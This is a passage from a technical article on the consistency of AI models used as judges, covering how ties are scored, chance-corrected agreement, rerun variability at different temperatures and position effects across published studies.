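Balanced labels, which the paper cites, don't explain the gap either, because they lower the baseline. RewardBench has a higher baseline than MT-Bench, at about 1/2, but its average gap is only about 10 points because judges make fewer errors there and both measures cover the same items. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.956 would give a kappa of 0.912, close to the reported 0.898.

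### Ties made by swapping the answers

Many of the ties recorded for GPT-4 on MT-Bench came from the scoring rule rather than from GPT-4's own verdicts. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, gave an answer the win only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and recorded every other result as a tie. A tie could therefore mean that GPT-4 rated the answers equal or that its verdict changed when they switched places.

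This rule changes how often random judges agree. If a judge guesses win, loss or tie in each order, there are nine equally likely combinations. Only one gives a win and only one gives a loss, so 7/9 of the final verdicts are ties. Two such judges agree with probability

(1/9)² + (1/9)² + (7/9)² = 51/81 = 63.0%.

A judge that guesses only win or loss, with equal probability, can produce four combinations over two verdicts, and two of these are contradictory. If contradictory verdicts count as ties, its final results are 1/4 wins, 1/4 losses and 1/2 ties, so two such judges guessing independently agree with probability 1/16 + 1/16 + 4/16 = 3/8.

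| How the judge chooses | Final ties | Two runs agree | Three runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses win, loss or tie, in one order only | 1/3 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Guesses win, loss or tie, in each order | 7/9 | 63.0% | 47.3% |
| Guesses win or loss, in each order | 1/2 | 37.5% | 15.6% |
| Always picks the answer shown first | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last judge's final verdicts never change, even though they don't depend on the answers. The baseline also depends on the rule for combining the verdicts from the two orders. If a win in one order and a tie in the other count as a win, and a loss and a tie count as a loss, each final outcome has three of the nine combinations and the baseline returns to 1/3.

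Zheng and colleagues give 33% as the random baseline for all comparisons with ties, including those between two swapped judges. That is too low if "random" means guessing in each order, because two such guessers would agree 63% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed on 68% of comparisons with ties counted, only 5 points more. But these judges weren't guessing, because they chose opposite winners only about 2% of the time. The baseline should be calculated from the final verdicts, after the swap rule is applied. About 36% of these judges' verdicts were ties, so if wins and losses were equally common, the baseline from pooled shares was 0.36² + 2 × 0.32² = 33.4%, close to the paper's 33%.

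The number of ties created by swapping the order of the answers varies widely. In one test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce two answers of similar quality. Claude-v1 favoured whichever came first in 75% of cases, all of which would become ties. GPT-4 favoured one position or the other in 35%. When GPT-4 judged answers from different models, its verdict stayed the same after the swap in 67.5% of cases for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, but in 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

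That pattern is the best argument for the rule, since a preference that depends on order is often a sign that the answers are close. But consistency also varies by subject. Verdicts stayed the same after the swap in 86% of cases for mathematics and coding and in only 36% for the humanities, and the researchers note that judges could be confident about mathematics and still be wrong.

Swapping can lower exact agreement while making the judge more dependable. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability 80% and answer B otherwise, regardless of order. Two single-order runs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and name opposite winners the other 32% of the time. With the swap rule, the final verdict for A is a win 64% of the time, a loss 4% and a tie 32%. Two runs now match 51.4% of the time, but they name opposite winners only 5.1% of the time. If we exclude pairs of runs in which either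 verdict is a tie, agreement is 88.9%. An evaluator who looked only at exact agreement would conclude that the swap had made this judge worse.

### When a tie matches anything

Some evaluators count a tie as agreeing with any verdict, so only a win against a loss is a disagreement. This makes sense if a tie means "I can't tell", because being unsure doesn't contradict anyone else's verdict. But under this rule, a judge that always answered "tie" would agree perfectly with every other judge.

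The chance baseline is high under this rule. If win, loss and tie are equally likely, two random verdicts are a win and a loss with probability 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so they agree with probability 7/9, or 77.8%. Three runs disagree only if they include both a win and a loss. Of the 27 possible sequences, 8 contain only wins and ties and 8 contain only losses and ties. The sequence of three ties is in both groups, so 15 sequences count as agreement. The all-runs baseline is therefore 15/27, or 55.6%, compared with 11.1% under the strict rule.

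*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement under both rules. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each generated job interviews in two ways, from a single prompt or with two agents playing the interviewer and the candidate. The same two models then judged which of two interviews was less likely to be AI-generated, or declared a tie. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the others are calculated from them.

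| Interviews compared | Strict agreement | Lenient agreement | One tie | Opposite winners | Highest possible agreement with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent GPT-4o, two-agent Llama | 30.5% | 86.5% | 56.0% | 13.5% | 69.3% |
| Two-agent GPT-4o, one-prompt GPT-4o | 40.0% | 91.0% | 51.0% | 9.0% | 81.6% |
| Two-agent GPT-4o, one-prompt Llama | 56.5% | 89.0% | 32.5% | 11.0% | 83.7% |
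| Two-agent Llama, one-prompt GPT-4o | 72.0% | 97.5% | 25.5% | 2.5% | 96.6% |
| Two-agent Llama, one-prompt Llama | 76.5% | 99.0% | 22.5% | 1.0% | 98.7% |
| One-prompt GPT-4o, one-prompt Llama | 52.5% | 87.0% | 34.5% | 13.0% | 80.2% |

In the first row, agreement rises from 30.5% to 86.5%, but the baseline for equal thirds also rises, from 33.3% to 77.8%. After correction for chance, agreement rises from −0.04 to 0.39. The last column gives the highest possible tie-excluded figure, because it assumes that none of the strict matches were ties. The two judges therefore chose the same winner in at most 69.3% of the cases where both chose one.

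The baseline is higher still when one side nearly always wins. In comparisons of two-agent interviews with one-prompt interviews, GPT-4o gave the two-agent version 71% wins and 2% losses, and Llama gave it 86% and 3%. If their verdicts were independent, one judge would choose a win and the other a loss with probability 0.71 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.86 = 3.9%, so lenient agreement would be about 96% by chance. The reported rates for the four such comparisons range from 89% to 99%.

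De Baer and colleagues suggest that the lenient rule lets the judges express uncertainty. If both judges were uncertain about the same interviews, their ties should often coincide. GPT-4o returned a tie in 32% of comparisons and Llama in 17%. These rates sum to 49%, which counts each comparison where both judges returned a tie twice. On average, exactly one judge returned a tie in 37% of comparisons, so both did in about (49 − 37) / 2 = 6%. If the judges' ties were independent, both would return a tie in 0.32 × 0.17 = 5.4% of comparisons. Knowing that one judge returned a tie therefore helps very little in predicting whether the other did.

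Weighted coefficients are a compromise between the strict and lenient rules.

### Keeping unresolved verdicts as a third category

A verdict that changes with the order of the responses can be left out of an agreement figure instead of being counted as a tie. In *JudgeProfile*, judges compared pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. If a judge's verdict on an attribute reversed when the responses switched places, or if the judge found no difference, *JudgeProfile* treated that verdict as unresolved and left it out of the main agreement figure.

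By that measure, the 21 judges agreed more about attributes (88.2% on average) than about which response was better (74.0%). The researchers call this a hidden consensus. In the main analysis of 19 judges, even two judges who chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had resolved, but both had resolved only 22% of the attribute comparisons.

Keeping "unresolved" as a third category reverses the comparison, with an average kappa of 0.491 for overall choices and 0.425 for attributes. The judges often agreed on which response had more of an attribute when both gave a stable answer, but they disagreed much more about whether there was a clear difference.

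An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two judges each resolve half of the comparisons, 30% of all comparisons are resolved by both, and directions are evenly split. If the judges agree on 90% of the comparisons they both resolve, the two-outcome kappa is 0.80. Over all comparisons, they give the same direction on 27%, give opposite directions on 3%, and both leave 30% unresolved. Only one judge resolves each of the remaining 40%. Three-category agreement is therefore 27% + 30% = 57%, the baseline is 0.5² + 2 × 0.25² = 37.5%, and kappa is 0.31.

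The order check only partly explains the reversal. When the researchers used one reading of each attribute, so that changing the order could not leave a verdict unresolved, the three-category kappa was 0.431, still below 0.491. They also caution that the comparison between overall choices and stable attributes is uneven, because judges gave their overall choices in only one order. Neither result is wrong, but the claim that judges agree on attributes holds only for comparisons where both judges pick a winner.

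### When the judge gives scores

A judge that scores each answer separately may never return a tie. The evaluator must then decide how small a difference in scores counts as a tie, and that decision sets the tie rate.

*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, and people compared pairs of slides and chose A, B or a tie. Of the 4,270 votes, 1,280 (30%) were ties. On the other 2,990, GPT-5.4 gave the person's choice the higher score 72% of the time.

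Agreement was 87.0% when the scores differed by at least ten points but only 46.7% when they differed by less than two, about the same as tossing a coin. A slide's score also varied by about three points between runs, so the researchers treat differences below two points as ties.

That threshold affects 306 of the 2,990 votes. Without any change in the scores, dropping those votes would raise agreement from 72% to about 75%, and counting each as a mismatch would lower it to about 68%.

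Fan and colleagues compare the judge's 72% with an agreement rate of 59% between people. The size of the judge's lead depends on whether the 59% includes ties. If it does, a tie share of 30% gives a chance baseline of about 33.5% when the other votes divide evenly, and the chance-corrected human figure is 0.38. If it doesn't, the baseline is 50% and the corrected figure is 0.18. The judge's 72% corresponds to 0.44, so its lead is modest if the human figure includes ties and large if it doesn't.

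### How papers report ties

Papers often don't report which rule they used. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on AI judges and found that some exclude ties and abstentions while others merge them with another verdict. The papers almost never present this as a deliberate choice.

The survey's main argument concerns judges that can answer "cannot assess" as well as "met" or "unmet", but it also applies to ties. An evaluator can exclude the third verdict, merge it with one of the others, or keep it as a separate category. Rao and Callison-Burch show that these options estimate different quantities. For example, merging ties with losses changes the question to whether A won.

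An agreement figure that excludes ties describes the judge's performance on all items only if its ties are unrelated to how it would have answered if forced to choose. That is unlikely for an AI judge. GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts on MT-Bench clustered where the two models were close in quality, so the items that remained after dropping ties were probably easier than average.

Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend naming the rule beside every agreement figure, reporting tie and abstention rates as separate results, and giving the coverage (the share of items kept) whenever a figure excludes items. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's result would read "85% agreement on 64% of comparisons". They also warn against comparing kappas from samples with different abstention rates.

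The most useful addition to an agreement figure for win, loss and tie is the full three-by-three table of one set of verdicts against the other. It contains the shares of same winners, double ties, single ties and opposite winners, and the shares of wins, losses and ties in each set. Readers can then calculate agreement and its chance baseline under whichever rule suits their decision.

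## How often do AI judges repeat their verdicts?

At temperature 0, two runs of the same judge have disagreed on 0.13% to 21.2% of comparisons. The rate depends on the judge, how close the two answers are, and whether the judge writes out its reasoning. Random sampling can raise disagreement further.

### Three runs with random sampling

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge 761 MT-Bench comparisons three times each at temperature 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of comparisons. Uniform guessing among win, loss and tie would produce 11.1%, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.613 − 0.111)/0.889 = 0.56.

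The earlier bounds on its pairwise agreement, 61.3% and 74.2%, become 0.42 and 0.61 after the same kind of correction.

The published alpha isn't on this scale, because Haldar and Hockenmaier used an ordinal version that ranks a tie between a win and a loss. When wins and losses are equally common, this version counts a change between a tie and either of the other verdicts as a quarter of a change between a win and a loss, as quadratic weights do.

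The alpha roughly indicates how often Qwen 3 reversed its winner. Suppose 20% of its verdicts were ties and the rest were split evenly between wins and losses. By chance, 32% of pairs would contain a win and a loss, and another 32% would contain a tie and a win or loss. The second kind of disagreement counts a quarter as much, so the expected weighted disagreement is 0.32 + 0.32/4 = 0.40. An alpha of 0.563 means the observed disagreement is 43.7% of that, or 0.175. Between 11% and 15% of pairs of runs must have named opposite winners for the 38.7% of items without full agreement to produce this total.

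Qwen 3's repeated verdicts agreed with one another only slightly more than different people's votes did on the same comparisons. The human votes had an alpha of 0.478.

The three models were more consistent when they only had to say whether a summary matched its source. Alpha was 0.326 for Llama, 0.628 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.788 for Qwen 3. If the two verdicts were equally common, those values correspond to pairwise agreement of 66%, 81% and 89%. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found that the number of runs had no significant effect on self-agreement, which is expected because the measure averages over pairs.

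Turning sampling off makes a locally run judge give the same verdict every time, but Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that it also lowers accuracy. The loss was small compared with an average sampled run. Accuracy on the summaries fell by 0.7 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for Qwen 3, each no more than one standard deviation across runs. Most of the loss they report comes from comparing the unsampled judge with a majority vote over three sampled runs, and voting cannot help a judge whose verdicts never vary.

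### Fifty runs with shuffled answers

Yagubyan tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1 on 29 pairs of answers deliberately close in quality. Over 50 trials per question, the mean flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, respectively. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because a few questions produced most of the flips.

The average majority share was 86.4%. Corrected for chance, it is 0.69 if chance is modeled as a fair coin flip and 0.77 if it is modeled as a uniform guess among three verdicts. The question with the highest flip rate, 56%, had "tie" as its most common verdict.

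Some of the flips may have come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan randomised in every trial. A judge with no random variation that always picked whichever answer came first on a question would choose each answer about 25 times in 50 trials, for a flip rate of around 44%. Of the 58 flip rates (29 questions and two judges), ten were between 36% and 46%, close enough for order alone to explain them.

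The paper's separate evidence of position bias is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o-mini most often chose "A" on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first answer shown. But "A" is also the label for GPT-4o-mini's own answer, and "B" is the label for GPT-4o's. The per-question results suggest that the label refers to the writer, because they include 25 flip rates of exactly zero, some with "B" as the constant verdict. If "A" meant the first answer shown, the judge would have had to follow position perfectly in all 50 trials, choosing the first answer on some questions and the second on others. A consistent preference for one of the two texts is much more plausible. In that case, GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer its own answers, a possibility that Yagubyan acknowledges.

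Yagubyan also repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A small part of the fall comes from using fewer trials, since a fair coin's flip rate averages 37.7% over ten trials and 44.4% over 50.

GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips came from only seven questions, so the average flip rate on those questions was 0.079 × 29/7 = 33%. Yagubyan attributes these flips to the servers and rounding. If the order was still random, a judge that followed it on those seven questions would have produced a similar result.

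### Repeats at temperature 0

*Reliability without Validity* provides the widest set of repeats at temperature 0. It ran 17 of its 21 judges three to five times on each item and disabled caching so that the software could not return a stored answer. It also switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in models that have it. Mean test–retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench.

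The paper describes these figures as Krippendorff's alpha, but they look like pairwise agreement with no correction for chance. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had a majority share of 94.3% over three runs on MT-Bench, so 5.7% of its verdicts differed from the item's most common one. When one verdict in three differs, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of pairs that disagree should be roughly twice as large, or 11.4%. If the reported reliability of 0.889 is pairwise agreement, 11.1% of pairs disagreed, which is close to that estimate. Alpha would be about 0.83 or lower, because it divides the observed disagreement by the amount expected from chance, which is at most about two thirds with three outcomes. For the other judges with three runs, the disagreement implied by the reported reliability is also about twice the share of verdicts outside the majority.

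If the figures are pairwise agreement, they need correcting for chance. With A and B equally common and no ties, the means become (0.943 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.89 on MT-Bench and 0.82 on JudgeBench. With three equally common outcomes, they become 0.91 and 0.87. These judges repeated their verdicts much more consistently than the three open models did at temperature 0.6, but the two groups differ in model as well as temperature.

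Ayyagari found an even wider spread between judges. In the ten-run test described earlier on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, pairs of runs disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The fixed baseline model was an old version of GPT-4, so the verdicts may have been split unevenly among win, loss and tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairwise agreement of 95.1% would give a kappa of 0.93 if the three outcomes were equally common. Kappa would be only 0.74 if 90% of its verdicts favoured the newer model and the rest were split evenly between losses and ties.

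The highest rate of changed outcomes comes from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on the 500 prompts of a later version of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, two models with nearly equal scores. It judged each pair in both orders, giving one of five verdicts each time, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. Across three runs on the same day, with a fixed model version at temperature 0, 21.2% of outcomes differed between two runs.

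Nearly all of those changes were between a tie and a winner. The winner switched from one model to the other in only 2.0% of outcomes. Ties made up 18.5% of outcomes. If wins and losses were equally common, chance agreement based on pooled shares is 36.6%, and the observed agreement of 78.8% gives a kappa of 0.67. Yorke's own kappa is higher, at 0.763, because it uses linear weights on the five-level scale.

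### One judge, several repeat rates

The same judge can have very different repeat rates in different tests, even at temperature 0:

| Judge | Comparisons | Source | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ten models against an old GPT-4, Arena-Hard | Ayyagari | 0.13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | two Gemini models against each other, 80 Arena-Hard prompts | Ayyagari | 2.9% |
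| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-Bench | *Reliability without Validity* | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | JudgeBench | *Reliability without Validity* | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ten models against an old GPT-4, Arena-Hard | Ayyagari | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | two Gemini models against each other, 80 Arena-Hard prompts | Ayyagari | 6.2% to 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | MT-Bench | *Reliability without Validity* | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | JudgeBench | *Reliability without Validity* | 10.9% |
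| GPT-4.1 | two closely matched models, both orders combined | Yorke | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | the same, but the judge returns only a verdict | Yorke | 5.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varies about 70-fold. The lowest figure comes from comparisons that may often have had an obvious winner. It may also be low because the platform could reuse stored answers. Ayyagari didn't prevent this and therefore treats the measured rates as lower bounds. The tests also collected verdicts differently, since the 80-prompt test extracted them from free text while the full test forced the judge to fill in a verdict field.

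Combining two orders probably explains much of GPT-4.1's 21.2%. Each outcome depends on two separate calls to the judge, and a change in either can alter it. If each call had an independent 11% chance of altering the outcome, which is close to GPT-4.1's single-verdict rate on JudgeBench, at least one would do so 1 − 0.89² = 21% of the time. The comparison is rough because two changes can cancel out.

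Yorke's scoring rule also adds a little to the disagreement. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers one answer when the order is reversed, the average is half a point, which the rule counts as a win. Counting those cases as ties lowers the disagreement from 21.2% to 19.3%.

### What makes a verdict change at temperature 0?

Rounding differences between server batches, described earlier, are the best-documented cause. Ayyagari lists two others. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, other requests in the same batch can affect which parts are used. A provider may also spread requests over machines with different hardware. Ayyagari presents these causes as hypotheses, since the experiments measured only their possible effects.

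Where a model runs seems to affect how much its verdicts vary. In a review of earlier work, Yorke notes that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) found no variation in open models they ran locally at temperature 0. The variation in the studies above comes from models on shared servers.

Small numerical differences can change a judge's verdict even when the judge writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the classifier Jev five times over the same chemistry answers. Most of its probabilities changed at least slightly between passes, with only 4.2% to 35.8% identical in all five, depending on how they posed the question. The verdict changed in only about 3% of cases, all with an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. The logged model version was the same throughout.

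Luna, a language model in the same research, repeated its judgements less often, giving the same one twice on 71 of 82 cases (86.6%). With so few cases, its true repeat rate could plausibly be from 78% to 92%.

Writing out the reasoning creates more points where small differences can affect the verdict, because two candidates for any token may be almost equally probable and all the later text depends on which one is chosen. Yorke tested eight sets of instructions. Two runs disagreed on 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes under the four that asked for reasoning before the verdict, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% under the four that asked for the verdict alone.

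Under Arena-Hard's usual criteria, the short version also dropped instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so reasoning wasn't the only difference. A second set of criteria, which put accuracy first, had no instruction to write a reference answer in either version, and disagreement still fell from 19.3% with reasoning to 2.0% without it.

Verdicts may also change because the model has been updated, if the user requests it by a general name instead of a dated version. Yorke ran the default setup under such a name in May and again in August 2026, and about 19% of outcomes differed. But 21.2% of outcomes differed between runs on a single day in October, so these tests show no sign that the three-month gap added disagreement.

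### How much does the wording of the instructions add?

Yagubyan gave the two judges ten questions with two versions of the instructions, 20 times each. Both versions asked for the better answer or a tie, but one also told the judge to think step by step. The most common verdict differed between the two versions in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%).

The 25% figure includes some changes that would have happened anyway. If a judge is equally likely to choose either answer, two sets of 20 trials will often have different majorities even with identical wording. Yagubyan didn't run a second set with the same prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 25% came from the wording and how much from ordinary variation.

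Yorke did include that control, by repeating every version of the instructions unchanged. The table shows how often an outcome differed between the default instructions and an alternative, next to the average rate at which the two versions disagreed with themselves:

| Change to the instructions | Outcomes that differ from the default | Average disagreement on unchanged reruns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
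| Say that the task is coding assistance | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Ask for the verdict only | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

About three quarters of the 26.9% is ordinary variation, which would be easy to attribute to the new criteria without the reruns. The coding description had an even smaller effect. It added 2.2 points on the coding prompts, which is within the margin of error, and 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts, where the description was wrong.

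Asking for the verdict alone made the judge more repeatable but also changed its answers. Pairwise agreement between unchanged runs was 94.4%. If wins and losses were equally common, that gives a kappa of about 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the default. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. Yorke had almost no correct answers to check against, so the results don't show which version judged better.

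### Near-perfect repetition can hide an order effect

In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a test–retest figure of 0.992. But it changed its verdict on 18.9% of items when the two answers switched places. On JudgeBench, its test–retest figure was 0.979, and it changed 36.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

A judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still be influenced by the order of the answers. Suppose it recognises the better answer on 80% of items and picks whichever comes first on the other 20%. If every run uses the same order, the judge returns the same verdicts each time and scores 100% on every agreement measure. Reversing the order changes its verdict on 20% of items. More runs in the original order would never reveal this, because repeated runs only show the effect of things that vary between them.

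The next table compares the two kinds of change for eight of the judges. The "rerun" columns are one minus the test–retest figures, assuming those figures measure pairwise agreement.

| Judge | MT-Bench, rerun | MT-Bench, order reversed | JudgeBench, rerun | JudgeBench, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 21.9% |
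| GPT-4o-mini | 4.1% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.5% | 12.3% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversing the order changed about as many verdicts as running the judge again, so order itself had little or no effect. For Qwen 3 8B, order accounted for nearly all of the change. Ranked by repeatability alone, Qwen would come first on both benchmarks.

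Each JudgeBench item has one correct answer, so a judge that gives different verdicts in the two orders must be wrong in at least one of them. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts differed on 36.7% of items, so its average accuracy over both orders can't exceed 1 − 0.367/2 = 81.7%. Its reported accuracy was 64.5%.

The paper's headline measure of position bias is harder to interpret. It is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer, averaged over both orders, and it was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If a judge always picks a winner, this measure can't exceed half the rate of order changes. When the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, that answer wins once in first place and once in second, which keeps the share at 50%. Only items on which the verdict follows position can move the share. Order changes occurred on 18.9% of items, so the bias should be at most 0.095, about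 half the reported value.

Ties could explain the excess. A judge that ignored order but called a tie on 20% of items would favour the first answer in only 40% of its verdicts and score 0.10 for position bias. The rate of order changes is therefore better evidence that position influenced Qwen 3 8B's verdicts.

Repeating the runs separately in each order isn't enough either to show whether order affects individual verdicts, unless someone compares them item by item. Ayyagari ran the 80 comparisons of two Gemini models ten times in each order. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the runs disagreed at almost the same rate in both orders, 2.86% and 2.89%, and the same model won overall, so order didn't decide the winner. But the matching rates don't show whether order changed individual verdicts, because a judge that always chose the first answer would have a disagreement rate of zero in both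 orders.

Order effects might also explain part of Yorke's result for verdict-only judging. When a judge prefers whichever answer is shown first, and does so equally strongly in both orders, the two verdicts cancel and Yorke records a tie. A judge that consistently favored one position would therefore produce many ties and repeat them reliably, as the verdict-only version did. Comparing the verdicts from the two orders before averaging them would test this.

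### Judges from late 2026

More recent models still change some verdicts when the order of a pair changes. Park, Chang and Park (2026), in *CodeHOI*, had four AI models write code that simulates hands handling objects, such as lifting the lid off a pot. The same four models then judged images of the results, each comparing 120 pairs from 20 tasks in both orders.

| Judge | Preferences that changed with the order | Agreement between orders, corrected for chance |
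|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.8% | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.7% | 0.77 |

The judges had to pick a winner each time, so the last column uses a two-outcome baseline of 50%. A tie means that a judge picked different winners in the two orders, not that it found the results equally good. Each judge's tie rate is therefore the rate at which its verdict changed with the order.

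The sample is too small to rank the judges with confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 changed 24 preferences and GPT-6 Astra changed 14. Even if all 120 pairs were independent, the 95% intervals would overlap, at about 14% to 28% and 7% to 19%.

Park and colleagues also compared the judges with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on 69.2% of pairs, with a reported kappa of 0.60. These figures imply 23% agreement by chance. If the categories were win, loss and tie, and wins and losses were equally common, the judges' tie rates would give about 37% agreement by chance and a kappa of 0.51. The lower chance figure would make sense if the paper used five categories, one for each of the four competing models and one for a tie.

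Park and colleagues report no reruns in the same order, so the preference changes they found after changing the order include ordinary variation between runs. For example, if Claude Opus 5.5 would have changed 10% of its preferences on an identical rerun, half of the 20% it changed would have changed without any order effect.

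## What does one divergent verdict on an item show?

One divergent verdict on an item shows very little on its own. If a judge gives the same verdict on an item 90% of the time, about a quarter of three-run sets will still have two matching verdicts and one that differs.

To see why, treat each item as having its own probabilities of win, loss and tie, and each run as an independent draw from them. The item's *usual verdict* is the most probable one. In Khatchadourian's example, where it has probability 0.9 and only one other verdict ever occurs, three runs all match 73% of the time and split two against one the other 27%. If both other verdicts can occur, the three runs can also all differ:

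| Probabilities of the three verdicts on the item | All the same | Two against one | All different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 73.0% | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 72.9% | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 51.4% | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 23.2% | 62.4% | 14.4% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |

A two-against-one split has a probability of 66.7% when the judge is guessing evenly and 25.7% when its usual verdict has probability 0.9, so it is only 2.6 times as likely under guessing. Three different verdicts are about 16 times as likely under guessing, so they are much stronger evidence that the item is unstable.

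### How little three runs settle

Suppose one of three runs returns a tie, and let d be the probability of a tie on each run. The exact 95% interval for d is 0.8% to 90.6%, and values outside it would make so many or so few ties too unlikely. At the lower end, the chance of at least one tie is 2.5%, so 1 − (1 − d)³ = 0.025. At the upper end, the chance of at most one tie is 2.5%, so (1 − d)³ + 3d(1 − d)² = 0.025.

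The interval therefore runs from about 1% to 91%. The upper end is high because the verdict that appeared once can be the judge's usual verdict. With two possible verdicts, this happens in 10% of splits if the usual verdict has probability 0.9, and in 40% if it has probability 0.6. More runs narrow the interval slowly. One tie in ten runs gives 0.3% to 44.5%, and ten in 30 gives 17% to 53%.

Three matching verdicts settle little more. If a verdict has probability p, three runs all return it with probability p³, which is 5% when p is 0.368. At the one-sided 95% level, three wins are therefore compatible with a win probability of only 0.37. For n matching runs the limit is the nth root of 0.05:

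| Matching runs | Lowest compatible probability of that verdict |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Both calculations assume that the evaluator chose which verdict to study before seeing the results. Otherwise the evidence is weaker still. A judge guessing evenly among three verdicts will give the same verdict in all three runs 11.1% of the time, because any of the three verdicts can be the one that repeats. The chance of all runs matching falls below 5% with four runs, or with six if the judge is guessing evenly between two verdicts.

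Verdicts on other items can help show how stable one item's verdict is. Smyth and colleagues got eight matching classifications on 705 of 774 reports. For any one of those 705, the probability of the usual class could be as low as 69%, but they can't all be that unstable, because eight runs would then match only about 5% of the time.

By the same reasoning, a split from Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence of an unstable item than a split from a judge that is slightly unstable on every item. When Gemini's verdict on an item changed at all in Ayyagari's ten runs, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. With two verdicts, a 9–1 split gives 20% disagreement, 8–2 gives 36% and 7–3 gives 47%, so its unstable items were typically much less stable than 90/10. On most other items its verdict never changed.

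### The danger of rerunning only the splits

Rerunning only the items that split can mislead, because the first runs exaggerate how unstable those items are. If the judge has a 90% chance of giving one verdict and a 10% chance of giving another on every item, the items that split in three runs will each show one dissent in three. In new runs, the less likely verdict will appear only 10% of the time. The judge would seem to have become more consistent, but only because the evaluator chose items on which it had happened to disagree with itself. Adding seven new runs to the original three doesn't fully remove the effect, since the less likely verdict would still make up about 18% of the ten verdicts on average.

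An unstable item can also look stable if its verdicts happen to match. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict 98% of the time on 900 stable items and chooses between two verdicts at random on another 100. Over three runs, the verdicts differ on about 53 of the stable items and 75 of the unstable ones. So 41% of the items with differing verdicts are stable, and 25 unstable items get the same verdict every time.

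Medical testing has a similar problem. The FDA, which regulates diagnostic tests in the United States, advises against "discrepant resolution", in which researchers retest only the cases where two tests disagree and then revise the results. Researchers who do this assume that both tests were right whenever they agreed. The FDA says that to estimate accuracy without bias, they must apply a trusted reference test to the cases where the tests disagreed and to some where they agreed. Repeating one of the original tests does not help them estimate accuracy. Similarly, running an AI judge more times can show its usual verdict, but not whether that verdict is right.

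### What the kind of change suggests

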